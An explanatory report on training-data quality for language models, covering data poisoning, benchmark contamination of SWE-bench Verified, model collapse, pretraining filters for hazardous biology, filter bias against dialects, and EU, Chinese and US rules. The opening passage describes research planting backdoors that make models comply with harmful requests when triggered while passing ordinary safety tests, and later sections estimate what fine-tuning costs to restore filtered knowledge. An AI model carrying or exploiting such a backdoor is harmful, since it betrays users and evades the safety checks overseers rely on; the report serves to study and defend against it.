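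The group also used fine-tuning to give Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused, so ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

A real attack on a commercial model would probably be harder than these results suggest. The researchers put the documents straight into the corpus, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the crawler, deduplication and quality filters. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Still, a corpus that is 99.99% clean is not necessarily safe. The remaining 0.01% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 26 million tokens, about sixty times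 the 420,000 poisoned tokens.

### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers, used to compare models. If a model's training data includes the tasks or answers, which researchers call contamination, the model's score partly measures memorization. Contamination doesn't necessarily make the model worse, but it misleads people who rely on the score.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects that OpenAI published in 2024. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. For more than a year, companies routinely quoted their scores on the benchmark when announcing new models. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures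 frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The first was contamination. The researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash recited both the bug report and the repair when given only the task's identification code.

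The second reason was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

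The faulty tests and the contamination made each other worse. Many of the faulty tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test required a parameter called "edit_only". In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it used the name in its answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A skilled programmer new to the project would have failed them, so contamination helped most on tasks that were poor measures of skill to begin with.

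OpenAI recommends that benchmark authors protect their files with passwords, and that developers filter out any document containing a canary string, a unique marker that authors add for this purpose. These measures could not have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks come from popular public code that developers have good reason to train on, and the projects' own release notes and code histories contain the answers without any marker.

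OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of those tasks were broken too, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so errors in them can affect those decisions as well as marketing.

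### Model output fed back into training

Models now write a growing share of the text on the web, and later models learn from it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of repeating this cycle many times. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. The models became worse at predicting real text with each generation, a decline the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

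The main cause is that rare things drop out of a finite sample. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and that each model generates 1,000 documents to train the next. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model has no examples of the disease to learn from, so it will not write about it, and no later generation of models can recover it. Common subjects remain and take up more of the data with each generation.

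This result depends on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers normally add new data to what they already have. In their experiments, models that trained on the real data plus all the synthetic data so far did not collapse. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

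1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other.

Filtering does little to keep model-written text out of training data, because no classifier reliably separates it from human text across the web. Keeping old data works better, because a crawl from 2015 contains almost no text from modern language models. A developer who knows when each document was collected can therefore always include some text that people wrote.

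### Deep Ignorance: filtering out dangerous knowledge

AI companies worry that their models could help people with little training to build biological or chemical weapons. They usually train a model to refuse such requests and screen its inputs and outputs. These measures are weak for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can switch off the screening, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can often undo the refusal training. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the user would have to teach the material to it from scratch.

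O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge of a proxy, biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, using a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio.

The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. A small classifier then classified the others by whether they were actually about the target subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

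The group's stronger filter used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both filters erred on the side of removing too much.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, while guessing gives 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On this version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Overall, they did no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge outside biology.

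The group then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of chosen topics.

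Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using supplied text this way, so the two methods complement each other, but neither method nor any combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company that keeps its model's parameters private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text, by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

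They also tried adding documents with false information about the subject. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, possibly because even false biology familiarised the models with the test's vocabulary.

Filtering may keep a model from learning certain facts but fail to change how it behaves. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text, whereas precise technical facts appear in only a few documents. The experiments on text about AI support this, since filtering that text out changed behaviour much less than adding aligned documents did.

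### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone able to run 100 can run more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. Getting the right text may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

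Filtering can be inexpensive to reverse when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are largely public, restored the predictions for at most $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a barrier for much larger models. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

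*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole-document filtering, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering also did less damage to related knowledge of biology, because a useful document could stay in the corpus without its medical passages.

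Their results on fine-tuning are less encouraging for document filtering, the kind most developers use. They compared filtering with unlearning, a post-training method that tries to erase knowledge a model already has. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to defeat token filtering as to defeat unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to defeat document filtering.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found document filtering weaker still. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the corpus and trained a model of about a billion parameters on the rest. Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, was enough to make it as good as an unfiltered model at predicting such articles. The unlearned model needed 150,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with a step that adjusts the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse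 at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

The figures of 100,000 tokens and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* are hard to reconcile, most likely because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the filtered model could predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one. A model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, which is closer to what an attacker would want. The models, subjects and filters also differed. On present evidence, filtering delays an attacker who has the right text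 and some skill, and may stop one who has neither.

### What developers report

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The filtered model scored 30.8% on a test of related knowledge, compared with 33.7% without filtering. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering cut the model's above-chance score by about a third, with no significant loss on other tests. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

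They also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well it filters. A large model given written instructions was their most accurate classifier on labelled examples that a model had written. But when they added it as a second check on the real corpus, the trained model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filtering at all. They suspect that the artificial examples were too unlike real web pages.

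Anthropic has since explored an alternative to filtering, together with the company AE Studio. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how the method confines knowledge of each sensitive subject to its own group of parameters, which the developer can delete for most users and keep for others, such as a vetted virology laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with general science for any method to separate the two.

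Other companies say less about their filtering. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies "are incredibly secretive" about such work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data among the things its developers filtered out, but its section on filtering gives no quantities or error rates.

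Error rates matter because filters mistakenly pass some harmful text and remove some useful text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which people reviewed individual sentences. The filters had passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two separate safety classifiers rated unsafe. The reviewers also identified 76 sentences of practical advice that they thought worth keeping, including one whose removal would have deprived people with a medical condition of useful health information.

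### What a developer can find before training

Developers can find a defect before training if they know exactly what to look for. They can compare images with databases of known abuse material and search a corpus for the text of published benchmarks. These checks take little effort, so developers have little excuse for skipping them. The checks will still miss new abuse images and benchmark answers paraphrased in a project's release notes.

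Dangerous knowledge is easy to find by topic, but developers can only tell whether removing it worked by testing the trained model. Anthropic's researchers discovered this with their most accurate classifier. Model collapse also appears after training, as a gradual loss of rare knowledge from one generation of models to the next. A developer can prevent it by keeping enough real data, without having to detect anything.

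Poisoning is the hardest problem to catch, both before and after training. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions are easy to miss, and the trained model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. If a user finds the phrase by accident, a developer that has kept the corpus and a record of its sources can search for the phrase and trace where the documents containing it came from.

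## What counts as good data, and who should decide?

Nobody argues for keeping abuse images or planted documents in a corpus, but most of what developers remove is ordinary text, such as forum posts, song lyrics and shop listings, that they consider low quality. Quality is fitness for a use, so it depends on what the developer wants the model to do. In practice, developers use a small classifier to apply their standard to billions of documents, so people make most of the judgement when they build the classifier.

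### How a classifier scores a document

A developer usually starts with two sets of example text. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), the good examples are typically well-edited text such as Wikipedia pages, and the bad ones are spam or irrelevant pages. In the simplest version, the software turns each document into a list of features, such as the words and word pairs in it, and training gives each feature a weight. To score a new document, the software adds up the weights of its features and converts the total, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

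score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 1.1 gives a score of 0.75, and a total of −0.8 gives 0.31. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, they keep the first document and discard the second. The score only measures whether a document looks more like the good examples than the bad ones, not whether it is true.

A newer method replaces the two sets with grades. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, a large language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier was then trained to predict the grades, and only pages it scored at least 3 were kept. The instructions to the grading model define quality, and other developers can copy them. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, used FineWeb-Edu's instructions in the original English and in Arabic translation. Criteria written for English pages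 therefore helped determine which Arabic pages counted as educational. Tahakom's classifier reproduced the grades only moderately well. Its macro F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the grades, was 0.48 out of a possible 1, close to the 0.50 of FineWeb-Edu's own classifier.

Developers now validate a filter mainly by training a small model on the text it keeps and checking the model's benchmark scores. The Tahakom team trained models of about a billion parameters from scratch on 25 billion tokens each. Their educational filter kept 136.9 billion words and a rival filter kept 170.6 billion. Both improved on unfiltered, deduplicated text, but the team preferred the educational filter because it gave the highest accuracy. This method is reasonable because it is repeatable and doesn't depend on one engineer's taste. It also means that good data is whatever raises scores on the benchmarks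 the developer happened to pick, many of which are academic exams.

The test can also be circular. For *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, the researchers hid benchmark questions in a large corpus and checked how several quality classifiers ranked them. The classifier behind DCLM, another popular corpus, put every question from two well-known benchmarks in its top 5%. One was MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and the other was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Suppose some of those questions have leaked onto the web, and a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents. The questions all survive, so their share of the corpus rises by a factor of

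1 / 0.05 = 20

This contamination inflates the model's score, and the developer concludes that the filter works. The researchers' own classifier did not noticeably favour benchmark questions, so developers can avoid this problem. The experiment does not show how much of any published improvement came from leaked questions, because that depends on how many had leaked to begin with.

Classifiers can also learn irrelevant features. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the good examples in its experiments. These texts were shorter than the web documents used for comparison, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. The paper also found that filtering helped by discarding the worst text, and that the remaining documents did not particularly resemble the good examples. The best share of the corpus to keep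 depended on how much computing power the developer had, so the same page could be good enough for one developer and not for another, even if both wanted the same kind of model.

Style affects the result too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. This change alone flipped FineWeb-Edu's classifier from rejecting to accepting about 7% of the documents.

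### Whose writing the filters remove

The best-known early audit examined C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl's archive. Google had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that this filter removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It also removed non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

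*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later reported document counts for C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the total from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. It reduced the number that software classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

Quality filters raised a similar concern. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from American high-school newspapers with the type of filter used for early large language models. Because the articles belonged to the same genre, differences in score gave some indication of the writers' circumstances. According to the summary in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters trained on Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

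Deas and colleagues checked twelve newer corpora for the same problem. They found African American Language in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. They also ran 16 filters on text in African American Language and in the variety of English associated with White Americans. Most filters were more likely to keep the latter, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

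The counts are less reliable than they look. The researchers asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics, to check a sample from C4. They found identifiable features of the language in only 23% of the texts that the software classified with the most confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Part of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and RedPajama-v2 may therefore come from FineWeb-Edu having less spam.

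The three speakers also judged whether texts were suitable for a language model to produce. The researchers concluded that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be unsuitable. But the speakers, who came from the same language community and had similar training, agreed with one another about suitability only slightly more often than they would have by chance. They agreed no more often than chance on whether a text was stereotypical.

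Quality filters and filters for harmful content involve different judgements, and developers cannot substitute one for the other. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most toxic text in place, while the harm filters removed mentions of women more than mentions of any other group studied.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compares four harm filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The list of sexual terms used for the C4 dataset flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. The filters differed most on sentences that mentioned Central Americans, of which the list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities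 flagged 0.4%. A developer who chooses between these two filters is probably unaware of how much the choice affects which people appear in the training data.

Two linguistics students reviewed the flagged text and would have kept 88.5% of it. This figure can't be taken as the filters' error rate in normal use, because there were only these two reviewers and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

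These audits show that filters remove some people's writing more often than others'. They do not measure the effect on a finished model, which could be small if later training makes up for the loss.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have begun to define good data themselves. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used for training, validation (tuning a model during development) and final testing of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of these systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit.

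The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires these datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Each term depends on the system's intended purpose. Suppose a company is developing software to rank applicants for nursing jobs in Portuguese hospitals:

- *Relevant* data has a bearing on that purpose. Records of how a technology firm hired programmers would probably not qualify.
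- *Sufficiently representative* data has suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the company intends the system to be used. If many applicants trained in Brazil, the data should include enough of them. The company can combine several datasets to achieve this, and it must consider the geographical and practical setting. The article gives no minimum number.
- *To the best extent possible, free of errors* is a duty to make an effort, and the company does not have to guarantee a perfect dataset. The Commission's original proposal had no such qualification, and critics questioned how anyone could enforce it.

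The company must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article emphasizes feedback loops, which could arise here because the software's rankings would influence which nurses the hospitals hire, and records of those nurses might later become training data.

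To check for bias against an ethnic group, the company needs to know which applicants belong to it, and EU privacy law normally restricts the use of such information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, therefore makes an exception. A company may use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would work. It must not let other parties access the data, and must delete the data once the bias is corrected. The amendment also extends the exception to developers and deployers of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias.

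The same regulation postponed Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as surgical robots. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The missing standards are a serious problem because they would help engineers test whether data is "sufficiently representative". Until 2 December 2027, a company that makes hiring software can decide this for itself, and no regulator can use Article 10 to demand its reasons.

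Article 10 is also not well suited to how developers now build software. If the company adapts a general-purpose language model, most of the data that shaped its product belongs to the model's developer. The company can examine its own hiring records for bias, but it would struggle to examine a pretraining corpus it has never seen.

### Why a representative dataset does not make a model fair

A dataset can represent reality accurately and still teach a model to discriminate. Suppose that 600 men and 400 women applied for jobs at a hospital over ten years, and that 30% of each group were suitable. The recruiters hired all 180 suitable men but only 60 of the 120 suitable women. The hospital's records are complete and accurate, and they show that 30% of the men and 15% of the women were hired. A model trained on them to predict who gets hired will learn that women are half as likely to be hired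 as men. Deleting the column for sex may not help, because the model can often infer sex from other details, such as previous employers or gaps in employment. *Recital 67*, the AI Act's explanation of Article 10 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that historical data can contain bias and that bias can also arise when people start using a system.

Representative data can also lead to unequal accuracy. If 90% of a bank's customers belong to one group and 10% to another, a model that is right about 95% of the first group and 70% of the second has an overall accuracy of

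0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

Training optimises the overall figure, and a small improvement for the majority affects that figure far more than an equal improvement for the minority. The bank might correct this by collecting more records from the smaller group until each group made up half of the data. The dataset would no longer represent the bank's customers, but the model might treat the two groups more equally. Representative data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A developer can also change a model's behaviour in post-training with a small, carefully chosen dataset that represents no population.

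Better data may not make a system fair, even if it includes full information about the people in it. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that access to data on ethnicity does not guarantee that a developer can build a non-discriminatory system. Fairness also has several definitions that can conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a bank that approves the same share of each will generally have to reject more applicants who would repay in one group or accept more who would default in the other. The dataset cannot determine which outcome is preferable.

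Article 10's wording allows for most of this. It requires only "sufficient" representativeness, judged by the system's purpose. It makes looking for bias a separate duty, so a company that treated a representative sample as proof of fairness would be misreading it.

### China's tests for a training corpus

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical standards for data quality. Since August 2023, its rules for public generative AI services have required developers to use lawfully sourced data and work to improve its quality. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), gives the details and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the process companies use to register services that could influence public opinion.

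The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy" information by means of 29 risks, and it sets these tests for training data:

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
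| Filtered data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Records of where self-collected data came from | 1,000 items | Every item has a record |
| Compliance with bans on crawling | 100 items | No item came from a source that forbade collection |

Only the 5% limit and the general duties are in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

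Suppose a company wants to train a model on Chinese web text from a news archive and a discussion forum. It samples 1,000 documents from each and finds prohibited content in 18 news articles and 62 forum posts. The forum's rate of 6.2% is over the limit, so the company cannot use it. The company collects the news archive, samples it again with a similar result, filters it and ends up with 10 million documents. Reviewers then read 4,000 of them and find 110 with prohibited content. The limit is 160, so the corpus passes, with 97.25% of the reviewed documents free of prohibited content. Software checks a million documents and flags 15,000. The limit is 20,000, so the corpus passes this test too.

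If the reviewers' sample is typical, about 275,000 documents with prohibited content are still in the corpus. The estimate is fairly precise. Its standard error is

√(0.0275 × 0.9725 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0026

or about a quarter of a percentage point, and it would hardly change if the corpus were a thousand times larger. A sample of 4,000 is therefore large enough to measure common problems. It is useless against rare ones. If an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including even one, and one bad document would not cause the corpus to fail. The standard deals with this by separately requiring regular checks of the model for backdoors.

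The software test is weaker than its pass rate suggests. A company may use the same keywords and classifiers to filter its data and then to test it, in which case the test will miss whatever the filter missed.

Some of the 29 risks would be uncontroversial in most countries, including discrimination by sex or age, defamation and breaches of privacy. Others are political. The standard's first group of risks covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system and material that harms the country's image. The standard also requires providers that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. CSET, an American research centre, notes in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of a related draft standard, that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring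 criticism of Communist Party rule.

Under the standard, companies must keep at least 500 questions that a model should be willing to answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoided politics would not comply. Removing critical accounts from training data makes it easier for a model to give acceptable answers to such questions.

### Ideological neutrality in US federal purchasing

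In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

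Guidance issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires agencies to include the principles in their contracts and obtain basic documentation from the seller, such as its rules on acceptable use and a summary of the model, system or data. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order advises against demanding sensitive technical details such as a model's parameters.

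These rules apply to answers and set no tests for training data, so a developer could comply by changing its data, its post-training or the instructions it gives the finished model. They still raise the question of what mix of opinions to train on, because no corpus is neutral. A developer who keeps the web's existing mix reproduces the views of people who write a lot online, and one who adjusts it has to decide what the right balance is.

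A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and the order leaves private customers free to buy other models. But developers are unlikely to want a separate model for each customer, so a large buyer's preferences can affect everyone. The order is also hard to see as neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas as dogma.

### Who should decide?

Developers make most of these decisions now, and they have a good claim to make them. They understand how filters work and can test the effect of a change by training a model. They can also choose differently from each other, so one may keep a text that another rejects. Deas and colleagues found a 200-fold range between corpora, which suggests that this happens to some extent.

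The objection is that developers exercise this power privately and often out of habit. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, note that small teams usually design content filters with little outside input. They cite Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, whose filter blocked legitimate research about race and AIDS. Competition is also a weaker safeguard if developers copy one another's filters, as the Tahakom team did with FineWeb-Edu's instructions. Many developers will then exclude writing in a dialect that scores badly on a widely used classifier.

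Governments can bind every developer at once, and elected governments have a mandate to do so. Binding rules matter most for people who have no commercial value to a developer, such as a small minority of job applicants. The main objection is that governments may use these rules for censorship. The Chinese standard shows how easily censorship can be combined with ordinary consumer protection. Its single pass rate covers incitement against the socialist system, privacy and sex discrimination, so an assessor cannot enforce one without the others.

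The objection applies much less to rules about how a developer makes decisions than to rules about which ideas are acceptable. Article 10 requires a company to examine its data for bias and justify its choices in relation to a purpose, but it doesn't list opinions to remove. This leaves the developer a lot of discretion, which a regulator would have to be able to question. Governments and developers are also less separate than this comparison implies. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard.

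A third option is to let the people who produced the data decide. They know what their writing means and are among those harmed if a model misrepresents them. The most ambitious attempt came from BigScience, the research collaboration that built its own multilingual corpus. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite et al., 2022) describes the collaboration's approach, drawing on the work of participants from 60 countries. It proposes an international network of separate organisations that would host data and make it available to model developers under agreed conditions. Rights-holders, hosts and developers would all have a role in a shared body that set the rules.

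For its own corpus, BigScience had participants select and document sources in languages they knew. Even so, more than a third of the text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. The project shows that a large group can share these decisions, but also that collecting enough text this way is hard. It does not settle who can speak for a language. The three speakers who reviewed C4 would have given a developer conflicting advice, and a network with one representative per community would only have hidden their disagreement.

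Individuals have very little power on their own, because removing one person's writing makes no noticeable difference to a model. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public data trust to bargain on everyone's behalf. A trust is a legal arrangement in which a board manages something valuable for the benefit of others. This one would be national, with a board that reflected a range of views in society and reported to the legislature. It would work in four steps:

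1. The trust collects text from the web and feedback from the people who rate models' answers.
2. It offers incentives for commercial developers to get their data from the trust instead of collecting it themselves.
3. It checks that developers who agree to this use no other data.
4. It negotiates conditions, such as audits, and a share of the revenue from the resulting models.

The money would support people whose work the models draw on or replace. Chan and colleagues compare this to a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that goes to artists, and argue that payments would grow automatically as models took over more paid work.

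They recognise two main difficulties. The trust would need strong political support, and developers could reduce their dependence on it by training on synthetic data. The second problem has become more pressing as developers have used more model-written text. Another weakness is that the trust would collect web text on the public's behalf without asking each author, so a newspaper that objected to the use of its articles might be no better off. A board that controlled most training data would also be an attractive target for a government that wanted to censor that data, and a board that depended on royalties might be reluctant to refuse a developer.

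Huang and Siddarth prefer a range of smaller measures. They argue that copyright and privacy law focus on individual owners and are poorly suited to a resource that millions of people created together. Their suggestions include requiring companies to contribute high-quality data for public use and giving communities part ownership of models they help fine-tune. Communities probably have more bargaining power over fine-tuning data than over web text, because a few thousand good examples in a rare language are hard to replace.

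The public as a whole has the widest claim, because models affect people who have never written anything online. A developer or regulator could consult a representative group of citizens about which uses matter most, or publish information about its data and let people respond. The second approach depends on people reading and understanding what is published. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, draw on research into other compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels, and report that most people find them neither understandable nor useful. Consulting a representative group has a different problem, which is that majorities can overlook minorities. The group might reasonably decide that a rare dialect was not worth the cost of including, outvoting the people who speak it.

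Public consultation is more likely to work when the question is specific. Few people could give a useful opinion on the right threshold for a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, but residents of a city could say whether a housing-benefit chatbot should understand the way they speak. Before buying the system, the city could then require the supplier to test whether it does.

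## How are datasets documented, and how complete are the records?

To question a developer's choice of training data, people need a record of what the developer chose and why. Since 2018, researchers have designed several formats for such records. Audits of published records have found many of them incomplete or wrong.

### Records for people to read

The best-known format is the datasheet, proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans.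 They oppose automating the answers because creators would then not need to think about them.

The researchers revised the questions after testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. After hearing from outside lawyers, they also dropped questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead. This leaves legal judgements to the reader rather than the dataset's creators.

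Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, a format for documenting language data, in 2018. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the main fields of a data statement, which include the reason for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. To complete a data statement for C4, Google would have had to describe whose English the corpus contained. It might then have noticed how its word filter affected African American Language before outside researchers measured the effect.

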